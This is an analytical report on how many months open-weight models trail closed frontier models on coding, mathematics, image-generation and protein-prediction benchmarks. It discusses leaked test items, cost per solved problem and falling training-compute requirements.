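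The open-weight models differ more on unfamiliar tasks. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch and never added to the public projects, which Epoch AI notes limits the chance that models have trained on the answers. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were nearly tied on SWE-bench Verified, at 80.2% and 80.6% according to Kimchi, a company that blogs about open models. On DeepSWE, with the same agent software, Kimi solved 24% and DeepSeek 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28%. DeepSeek's result, unlike Kimi's, supports the suspicion that a model can score 80% on the older test and still be much weaker than that score suggests. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 10% of DeepSWE, so the problem isn't specific to open weights.

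### Why the measured lag may be too short

Leaked test items are the best-documented problem. SWE-bench tasks and their solutions come from public websites, so they can easily end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Leaks can inflate the scores of closed models too, but they make the lag look shorter when the follower has had more exposure. This is likely because the follower usually trains later, when more copies and discussions of the test are online.

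SWE-bench Pro also had a leak. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the original agent set-up left each project's full edit history readable, so an agent could look up a solution. The center hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, where the projects are hosted, but warned that its fixes might not cover everything.

Developers can also train for a test without having seen its questions. SemiAnalysis points out that they can build many practice environments that closely resemble a public benchmark. The model does get better at that kind of task, but the improvement may not extend to other programming work. A follower has an advantage here because it knows which tests the frontier model made famous.

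Passing the tests is a low bar. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed the automatic grader and would have rejected many of them. If open-weight models' patches are worse in ways the tests miss, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

Differences in agent software are harder to correct for. An agent program gives a model tools, manages its memory and decides when to stop, so the same model can score differently in different programs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says that Epoch significantly upgraded its program in February 2026. If a closed model was scored before such an upgrade and an open-weight model after it, part of the apparent catching up is due to the software. Terminal-Bench accepts results from many programs. On FrontierSWE, GLM-5.3 earned its second place while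 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program. The second version of FrontierSWE, from September 2026, removes this difference by running every model in the same minimal program, for up to 20 hours on each of 34 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*.

These problems do not explain all of the catching up, because it also appears in tests that avoid some of them. Scale AI ran GLM-4.5 and GPT-5 in the same program. On DeepSWE, Kimi K2.6 came within four points of Opus 4.6, a model about ten weeks older, which is within the margin of error. People who compared web pages without knowing which model had built them rated Kimi K2.6 only slightly below Opus 4.7. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* (2026) gives their April ratings as 1,529 for Kimi and 1,565 for Opus, so Kimi should win about 45% of their matches.

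SemiAnalysis ran most of its tests itself. On a mix of coding, research and customer-service tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. In the previous generation, an open-weight model had needed 8.5 months to pass o1-preview. The analysts still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. For demanding agent work, the five to six months that SemiAnalysis found is probably a better guide to the lag than the two to three months on the SWE-bench tests. METR's figure of eight months suggests that even five to six may be too short.

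### Why coding skill may spread quickly

Followers can train on coding without an expert to grade each answer, because a computer can run the code and supply the reward that reinforcement learning needs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. In METR's latest tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The material for coding tasks is also public, since open-source projects contain many thousands of past bugs with their fixes and tests.

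Demand for coding models gives companies behind the frontier a reason to use their limited computing power on coding first. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since it released the coding agent Claude Code in May 2025, so a cheaper model that does much of the same work has an obvious market. Z.ai, for example, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and focused the additional training on realistic software engineering.

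Easy checking and high demand also speed up progress at the frontier. Closed laboratories can check code automatically too, and they have more revenue to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average in the period SemiAnalysis calls the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the period before it. The two forces therefore explain why coding skill improves quickly everywhere, but they shorten the lag only if they help followers more than leaders, which is most plausible for short tasks with good tests. Floyd expects reliability on long jobs to spread more slowly, because it depends partly on agent software that the leading laboratories tune together with their models.

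## Mathematics

In mathematics, as in coding, a computer can often check an answer. Open-weight models have recently taken three to five months to match closed ones on competition problems. They do worse on research-level questions, and no open-weight model is known to have matched the strongest results of 2026.

| Level | First closed system | First open-weight match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
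| 50% on MATH | Minerva (50.3%), June 2022 | DeepSeekMath 7B (51.7%), February 2024 | 19 |
| 74% on AIME 2024 | o1 (74.4%), 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (79.8%), 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| 88% on AIME 2025 | o3 (88.9%), 16 April 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (92.3%), 25 July 2025 | 3.3 |
| Gold medal score, IMO 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model, 19 July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 November 2025 | 4.3 |
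| 39% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.5 Pro (39.6%, older version of the test), 23 April 2026 | Kimi K3 (39.0%), 27 July 2026 | at least 3.1 |
| 41% on miniF2F (formal proofs) | HyperTree Proof Search (41.0%), May 2022 | DeepSeek-Prover (46.3%), May 2024 | 24 |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | OpenAI, 20 May 2026 | none known | 6.5 by 5 December, unfinished |
| OpenAI's October collection of results | OpenAI, 6 October 2026 | none known | 2.0 by 5 December, unfinished |

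### From MATH to the AIME

MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, each with a single final answer. Google built Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters, by training an existing language model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Google reported that Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH with one attempt per problem, and 50.3% when Google used the model's most common answer from many attempts. Google never released Minerva's weights.

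DeepSeekMath passed 50% about 19 months after Minerva, with 7 billion parameters, about one seventy-seventh as many. It was free to download and inexpensive to run, and at two bytes per parameter its weights take up 14 gigabytes, small enough for a gaming card. It needed only one attempt per problem to pass 50%, and with voting over 64 attempts it reached 60.9%. The lag is shorter if the model may use tools. ToRA-Code, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, scored 50.8% in September 2023, 15 months after Minerva, by writing and running short programs, whereas Minerva had no calculator.

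The lags on the AIME are much shorter, and small models caught up unusually fast. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released alongside R1 scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, compared with o1-preview's 44.6%. A model that can run on a gaming card therefore trailed o1-preview by 4.3 months on this test, the same lag as the full R1. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, a model that can run on a gaming card took ten months to catch up with o1-preview.

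However, the AIME is a weak test of general skill. Each year's two exams have only 30 questions in total, every answer is a whole number below 1,000, and solutions appear online almost immediately. The 2025 exams took place in February, two months before OpenAI released o3 and five months before Alibaba released the Qwen model that matched it, so the answers had more time to enter Qwen's training data.

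### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is harder to pass by guessing because contestants are graded on full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six within the contest's time limits. Its 35 points were enough for a gold medal, although OpenAI had the proofs graded by former medalists, not by the IMO. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification.

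DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved five of the same six problems, came out 131 days later. DeepSeek had trained one model to find flaws in proofs and used its assessments to reward another for writing better ones. For each contest problem, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times (over 4,000 checks in the first round), and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The open-weight system matched the score, but it may not have done so within the contest's time limit, and the official solutions had been public for four months.

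The 2026 contest gives better evidence because its problems were new. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra generate, check and refine proofs without tools or internet access. It scored 30 of 42 points, the gold threshold that year. Kimi K3 got full marks when *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) ran it in a workflow of repeated solving and reviewing. Moonshot announced K3 in the month of the contest, so its training data is unlikely to have included the solutions. The open models trailed the closed GPT-5.6 on most of the science and programming olympiads in the study when they ran in OpenAI's ordinary Codex agent program without that workflow.

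A small model took longer to reach gold. SU-01 has 30 billion parameters, few enough for a compressed version to fit on a gaming graphics card. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that it scored 21 points on the 2025 problems when it answered directly, enough for bronze, and 35 when it could search and correct itself at length, enough for gold. The paper appeared in May 2026, ten months after the closed systems' results. The lag at the olympiad was therefore about four months for models of any size and about ten months for a model that could run at home.

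### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, nearly all of them private. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model may run Python code and use up to a million tokens. It must submit an answer that a program can check, but it doesn't have to prove the answer. Tiers 1 to 3 hold 295 problems. Tier 4, the most difficult, holds 43, of which 41 are private.

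Open-weight models were initially far behind in mathematics. Around the turn of 2026, Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* reported Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lag on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, when the general lag was three or four months. On Tier 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved one problem of 48. Epoch AI ran that model through an outside host and met so many errors that it used only a random sample of 100 problems from the lower tiers. It warns of a larger margin of error for the model's results in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

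Kimi K3 was a large improvement. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which lists Epoch AI's results up to mid-October 2026, shows that it solved 16 of the 41 private problems (39.0%), while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 12. Among closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0%, GPT-6 Astra 97.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 100%.

The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* put K3 far behind because the best closed models were already near 90% that summer. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 39.6% in April, about three months before Moonshot released K3's weights, and closed models then more than doubled that score in a few months.

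Three months is a minimum, because GPT-5.5 Pro's score comes from an older version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. Faulty problems lower scores, so an earlier closed model might have scored above 39% on the corrected set. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved 13% in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* comparison of October 2025 and 19.5% on the corrected set, although a larger token allowance may account for part of the rise.

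GPT-5 Pro and K3 can also be compared on the same version of the test. OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in August 2025, and K3, the first open-weight model on LLM Reference's list to beat its score of 19.5%, came almost twelve months later. Twelve months is an upper limit, because the list has only 26 models and an open-weight model from early 2026 that isn't on it might have beaten that score sooner.

The lag for the 90% level began no later than the summer of 2026. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October, six days after the newest entries on the list, and describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training and gains in every domain. It would have to score more than twice as high as K3 to end the lag. Unless it did, the lag stood at over four months in early December.

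OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath's development, has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the older Tier 4. This access could inflate the scores of OpenAI's models, but it does not explain Opus 5.5's score, since Anthropic does not have it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weakness in mathematics could be a sign of distillation. K3's score is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that K3 was about as good as the closed models of a few months earlier, and the frontier had just jumped.

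### Equal scores at unequal cost

The olympiad results mostly show later models matching a frontier model's score, or solving the same problem with no limit on cost. A user with many problems most needs a later model to solve them as reliably as the frontier model for the same money, and on FrontierMath an open-weight model can fall well short of that.

K3 launched at $15 per million output tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If each model wrote 200,000 output tokens per Tier 4 problem, the output alone would cost $3 per problem at K3's launch price and $2 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

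| | Kimi K3 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost of all 41 problems | $123 | $82 |
| Problems solved | 16 | 41 |
| Cost per solved problem | $7.69 | $2.00 |

K3 comes out almost four times as expensive as GPT-6.1 Sol. The token count is an assumption, but it doesn't affect the ratio as long as both models use the same number of tokens. To break even, K3 would have to use about a quarter as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol. Even on the 16 problems it can solve, K3 costs 50% more. K3.1 Pro has the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol, so at equal token use it would have to solve every problem to match it.

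Giving a weaker model more attempts narrows its gap with a stronger one only slowly. In Epoch AI's tests of October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems in total. The second run doubled the cost and so raised the cost per problem solved by half. If a weaker model lacks an idea that a problem requires, more attempts may never produce it.

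### Formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so a small program can check every step. If easy checking were enough to make a skill spread quickly, formal proof should have had one of the shortest lags between frontier and cheap models.

In early work on formal proof, the lag was longer, at about two years. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search proved 41.0% of the problems in the test set of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in formal language, in May 2022. DeepSeek-Prover passed that level in May 2024 with 46.3%, using 64 attempts per problem. The two systems used different versions of Lean, but that difference can't explain a two-year lag. Few developers worked on formal proof then, and there was far less Lean text to train on than ordinary code.

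In July 2024, Google DeepMind's closed AlphaProof proved three of that year's six IMO problems in Lean. People had translated the problems into Lean for it, and some proofs took up to three days. A companion geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to a silver-medal score. A year later, Harmonic's closed system Aristotle proved five of the six 2025 problems in Lean.

Open provers improved quickly on easier problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, proved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems but only 49 of the 658 in PutnamBench, which draws on a hard competition for university students. That summer Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, proved 86. By then ByteDance's closed Seed-Prover had proved more than half. Open provers had nearly caught up on miniF2F, but closed ones had only recently taken the lead on PutnamBench. Coding showed a similar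 pattern, with open-weight models matching closed ones on short tasks but not long ones.

Specialized provers now matter less because general models can write Lean inside an agent program that returns the checker's error messages. The workflow in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* proved all 672 problems in the current PutnamBench and 251 of 304 on Lean-Eval, another set of formal problems, where GPT-5.6's official result is 112. These totals do not measure how far open-weight models lag, because the workflow also runs on closed models. In a test on 50 PutnamBench problems, the underlying models solved between zero and three when asked directly, and all did best with the full workflow. Much of the skill in formal proof therefore lies in software that anyone can copy, which should help developers behind the frontier catch up.

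### Open research problems

Research results have no score for a cheaper model to match, so the lag has to be measured differently. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle formalized the proofs in Lean. This first batch is a poor starting point for measuring a lag because *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls the results low-hanging fruit, and one of the problems had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the IMO.

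The later results were major ones. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give their dates:

- On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
- On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Claude Fable 5, a closed model, had found it.
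- On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

A far larger collection appeared on 6 October, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes it to an internal frontier model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems, of which the model solved 63% fully and another 27% in special cases. They judge at least three to be of Fields Medal caliber. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model was not simply searching for exceptions. Anthropic's internal models have also settled major open problems.

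Nobody appears to have announced comparable work by an open-weight model. By 5 December 2026 the lag had reached 6.5 months for the unit distance result, 4.6 for the Jacobian counterexample, 4.1 for the August results and 2.0 for the October collection. These figures are minimums because none of the lags is known to have ended. The two-month lag is shorter than any completed lag in mathematics, so it is little evidence of whether followers are slow. The unit distance lag, which began in May, is more informative because it is already longer than both the AIME and the olympiad lags.

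The missing match could also be due to a lack of trying. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes but not failures, and often disclose neither the cost nor the human help involved. They add that nobody systematically gives different models the same open problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to prove these results. Both the start and the end of the lag are therefore uncertain. The internal model may have had the ability well before the announcement, and an open-weight model may have it now without anyone having paid to test it.

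A later model also cannot match a research result by solving the same problem, because the published proof may have been in its training data. A fair test gives every model the same open problems on equal terms. *FrontierMath Erdős* does this with 68 open problems, which Bloom selected from 652 for interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human guidance, at a cost of at most $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models resolved none.

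If GPT-6 Astra used its full allowance, each solution cost about $10,200. The solutions in the October collection may have cost a similar amount. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing per result, but OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to solve 372. If failures cost as much as successes, each solved problem cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000. A well-funded university group could afford that, so the cost of computing would not be the main obstacle for a follower whose model is good enough.

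## Image generation and protein structure prediction

Unlike most coding and mathematics problems, pictures have no right answer, so researchers usually rank image models by asking people which of two images they prefer. In 2022, an open-weight rival to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 appeared 4.5 months after it. Later lags have mostly been longer, and in September 2026 the best open-weight model was about ten months behind on one large set of votes. In protein structure prediction, where laboratory experiments supply the answers, a later model matched a restricted one on a standard test in four months.

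### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which generates pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 and gradually admitted users from a waiting list. Stability AI released the code and weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote that it was similar to DALL-E, but that the crucial difference was that anyone could download the whole model.

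Stable Diffusion was also cheap to run. According to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*, it should run on a single graphics card with 5.1 gigabytes of memory, about a sixth of what a top gaming card holds today. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 only on 28 September, 37 days after the public could first download Stable Diffusion, so the lag was negative if counted from open sign-up.

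Voters rated DALL-E 2 above Stable Diffusion, however. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* turns blind votes between pairs of pictures into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated *d* points below another should win 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the votes between them. DALL-E 2 has 542 points and Stable Diffusion 1.5, a slightly later version from October 2022, has 455, so Stable Diffusion 1.5 should win about 38% of votes against DALL-E 2. Version 2.1, from December 2022, has 548. The lag behind DALL-E 2 was therefore 4.5 months for a comparable tool and eight months for an equal one.

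### Why Stable Diffusion was cheap

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new one, it starts with random noise and cleans it up over many steps, guided by the user's description. Each step requires a full pass through a large neural network, which takes a lot of computation when the model works directly on pixels.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved this work into a compressed space. An encoder network first learns to shrink an image to a much smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder learns to restore it. The diffusion model then works only on the small grid, and the decoder turns the final result into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three color values each (786,432 numbers) becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each (16,384 numbers), so the diffusion network handles 48 times fewer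 numbers at every step.

The paper appeared four months before DALL-E 2. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who both worked on the paper, with leading the model's development. The 4.5 months are therefore the gap between two releases, and are weak evidence of how long it would have taken to copy DALL-E 2 from scratch.

### From GPT-4o to the models of 2026

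On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new image generator followed long descriptions and wrote legible text inside pictures much better than earlier systems. A month later, OpenAI began selling it to developers as GPT Image 1.

The table applies the threshold method to Artificial Analysis' ratings, which include models up to September 2026. The leaderboard gives only the month of each release, so the lags are in whole months. For DALL-E 2 and GPT Image 1, the lag starts at the first public demonstration.

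| Rating | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 542 | DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (548), December 2022 | 8 |
| 776 | DALL-E 3, September 2023 | Playground v2.5 (776), February 2024 | 5 |
| 874 | Midjourney v6, December 2023 | Infinity 8B (874), February 2025 | 14 |
| 915 | Google's Imagen 3, December 2024 | HunyuanImage 3.0 (944), September 2025 | 9 |
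| 1,010 | GPT Image 1, March 2025 | Ideogram 4.0 Quality (1,011), June 2026 | 15 |
| 1,028 | ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, September 2025 | Qwen-Image-2.1 (1,035), September 2026 | 12 |
| 1,100 | Google's Nano Banana Pro, November 2025 | none by September 2026 | at least 10 |

The median lag is 12 months when the unfinished lag is included by the Kaplan-Meier method. Most of the recent lags in coding and competition mathematics were much shorter. But there are only seven lags here, and small differences in rating change them a lot. Alibaba's first Qwen-Image, from August 2025, was clearly weaker than GPT Image 1, at 888 points. FLUX.2 [dev], which the German company Black Forest Labs released that November, came within ten points of GPT Image 1 and should win 49% of votes against it. Counting that as a match would cut the lag from 15 months to eight.

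Qwen-Image-2.1 was the best open-weight model in September 2026. The first closed model to score at least as high was Nano Banana Pro, so Qwen-Image-2.1's backward-looking lag was ten months. The frontier had advanced since then, and OpenAI released GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst on 8 September (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*). Sunburst scored 1,195 points, and Qwen-Image-2.1 should win only about 28% of the votes against it.

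The ten-month lag also applies to people using a gaming graphics card. According to gen-ai.news (2026), Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion parameters and runs on consumer hardware. The best open-weight language models, by contrast, are far too large for that. Alibaba's license covers research, but companies need a separate one for commercial use.

### How the choice of voters changes the lag

The lag for GPT-4o's image generation was much shorter on another voting site, LMArena (since renamed Arena), where visitors compare pictures from two unnamed models. Tencent's open-weight HunyuanImage 3.0 took first place there soon after its release in September 2025, six months after OpenAI's launch. Artificial Analysis, where the lag was 15 months, rates the same model 66 points below GPT Image 1. Quality settings may explain part of the difference, since Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's model on "high".

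Tencent's lead was brief. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) showed a Google model 80 points ahead of Tencent's on 3 December and an OpenAI model 112 points ahead by 16 December. Tencent's rating had fallen by only two points, so almost all of the change came from new closed models.

Artificial Analysis' ratings have shifted too. An earlier version of its leaderboard, from about mid-2026, ranked the "agentic" version of Nvidia's open-weight Cosmos3 fifth, 109 points behind GPT Image 2. In the later version, the gap is 178 points. Nano Banana Pro was not in the earlier top five, so Cosmos3 had overtaken it within six months, unless that table omitted Nano Banana Pro. But the later ratings put Cosmos3 107 points behind Nano Banana Pro.

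A change in who votes is a plausible cause. The earlier ratings came from visitors' votes on the site. Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* now combines the votes of a recruited panel with public votes from before 2026, and the company may have made the same change for text-to-image models. Whatever the cause, the measured lag grew from six months to more than ten, although the release dates did not change.

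By Arena's rankings, that lag may already be over. Qwen-Image-2.1 is ranked as the best open-weight model, and it may be close to Nano Banana Pro, since both are outside the top 15 for commercial design. MiniMax, a Chinese company, released the weights of its newer H3-Image in November, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026). H3-Image was three places below Nano Banana Pro in the same ranking.

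According to Arena (2026), Qwen-Image-2.1 has 87% of the leader's score in commercial design. The leader had 1,420 points on 21 November, and 87% of that is about 1,235. A model 185 points behind should lose about three in four votes against the leader. The percentage makes the gap look smaller than it is because Elo ratings have no natural zero point.

### Looks, text, editing and control

The gaps for particular skills are also large. The table's last column gives the share of votes the best open-weight model is expected to win against the leader. The November ratings for open-weight models are approximate because Arena gives them as rounded percentages.

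| Skill | Source and date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic images | Arena, 9 February 2026 | 1,254 | 1,155 | 99 | 36% |
| Legible text | Arena, 9 April 2026 | 1,292 | 1,161 | 131 | 32% |
| Editing | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | 1,181 | 1,074 | 107 | 35% |
| Editing | Arena, 16 November 2026 | 1,519 | about 1,367 | 152 | 29% |
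| Commercial design | Arena, 21 November 2026 | 1,420 | about 1,235 | 185 | 26% |
| Art | Arena, 29 November 2026 | 1,422 | about 1,223 | 199 | 24% |

Rendering text seems harder for open-weight models than photorealism, but the two rows are two months apart. In April, the photorealism gap in Arena's ranking was at least 106 points, so the real difference between the skills may be small. Portraits were a relative strength. In January 2026, Arena ranked Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 13th overall and sixth in portraits.

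Followers took six months to match GPT Image 1 in image editing, compared with 15 months in generating images from text. An open-weight Qwen editing model from September 2025 has the same rating as GPT Image 1, 982, on Artificial Analysis' editing leaderboard. Qwen-Image-2.1 is ten months behind on both the editing and text-to-image leaderboards.

These are all still measures of preference. Voters choose the picture they like better, so the more attractive one can win even if it leaves out something the user asked for, which a test with right answers would count as a failure. Small error rates also compound, as they do in long coding jobs. A model that gets 98% of words right produces a flawless 20-word poster in 67% of attempts, but one that gets 95% right does so in only 36%. Voters might find the two models' posters similar, but a designer would need nearly twice as many attempts with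 the weaker model to get a flawless one. A follower can therefore catch up in visual quality well before it offers the same control.

Poor prompts can also hide differences between models by adding noisy votes. When Arena removed about 15% of its prompts, including requests for a video or a written résumé, the ratings of strong models rose and those of weak ones fell.

Tests with checkable answers give mixed evidence on how precisely users can control image models. *GenAI Image Editing Showdown* (Willison, 2025) describes developer Shaun Pedicini's comparison of seven models on 12 editing tasks. Only Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-Edit removed all the brown candies from a glass bowl. OpenAI's and Google's models failed, but this one task proves little about control in general.

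凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's complete image system beat GPT Image 2, then seven months old, on several tests, including GenEval, which checks details such as the number and color of objects, and LongTextBench, which checks written text. On BizGenEval, Nvidia's system scored 86.0 to GPT Image 2's 83.2. GPT Image 2 stayed ahead on Qwen-Image-Bench and on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. Open-weight coding models similarly get their best results on older public tests.

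However, Nvidia's scores do not establish a seven-month lag for open weights. The company has released only the image generator, which is one component of the system (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*). The generator's license allows only non-commercial research and evaluation, and Nvidia's reference set-up uses four data-center chips.

### AlphaFold 3 and its replications

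A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. Researchers could use it only through a website with a daily limit, and the terms barred them from using it commercially or training similar models on its predictions. The paper described the method in detail, but the developers initially withheld the code and weights. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter protesting that decision.

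The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September 2024, 4.1 months after AlphaFold 3. One standard test, PoseBusters, measures how often a model places a small molecule within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a meter) of its measured position. Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77%, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Anyone could download the weights, at first for non-commercial use only.

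Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, six months after AlphaFold 3, with its training code and a license that allows commercial use. They reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. DeepMind had published AlphaFold 3's code about a week earlier and begun sharing the weights with academics on request.

The MIT team estimates that AlphaFold 3 also took roughly four times as much computing time to train as Boltz-1. The team trained Boltz-1 for about 68,000 steps with 128 examples each, or 8.7 million examples in total. AlphaFold 3 took nearly 150,000 steps with 256 examples each, or about 38 million in total.

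Xu and colleagues (2025) built a broader benchmark, FoldBench, and found AlphaFold 3 more accurate than the open models on most of its tasks. The lag of four to six months therefore applies to the headline results, and it was longer for some kinds of molecules.

### What the fast followers had to work with

Stable Diffusion and the AlphaFold 3 replications shared three advantages, the first of which was a published method. Latent diffusion was public before DALL-E 2 appeared, and DeepMind's paper described its algorithms step by step, so other teams could turn them into code.

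The training data were public too. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a public list of billions of captioned web images. The protein models were trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, where scientists have deposited measured structures for decades. DeepMind could restrict access to its model, but competitors could already get most of the training data.

A small organization could also afford the training. Stable Diffusion's model card lists 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to 256 chips running for about 24 days, and Stability AI's founder put the cost at about $600,000.

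Developers trying to match GPT-4o's image generation had less to work with, because OpenAI published neither a full method nor the training data, and the skill drew on a large language model that was itself expensive to train. Some later open-weight systems also resemble large language models in size or method. HunyuanImage 3.0 has 80 billion parameters, and Nvidia's new generator produces a picture token by token, much as a language model produces text. These differences may explain why the lag on Artificial Analysis' ratings was longer for GPT Image 1 (15 months) than for DALL-E 2 (eight months). The six-month lag for GPT-4o on LMArena counts against that explanation, as does Qwen-Image-2.1, which reached first place among open-weight models with only 7 billion parameters.

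## How falling training requirements let followers catch up

Developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. A follower that cannot afford to match a frontier model at its release may therefore match it later on the same budget. Estimates of the annual decline range from about twofold to sixtyfold. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 15 months to catch up. Open-weight models have usually taken 4 to 10 months, so followers either have other help or are less short of computing power than they seem.

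### Two rates of progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. It improves when researchers find better network designs or training methods, or collect better data. Because better data is included, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

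*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) separates two rates that people often confuse. Catch-up efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls each year. Anyone can estimate it from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier is the rate at which improved methods raise the highest capability developers can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with a hypothetical case, such as a model trained at today's scale with the methods of 2012. Researchers usually train a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolate to larger ones.

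Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier. Followers know that the leader's level is reachable, often know something about how the leader reached it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. A forecast of the lag therefore needs the catch-up rate, but most published estimates were meant to measure progress at the frontier.

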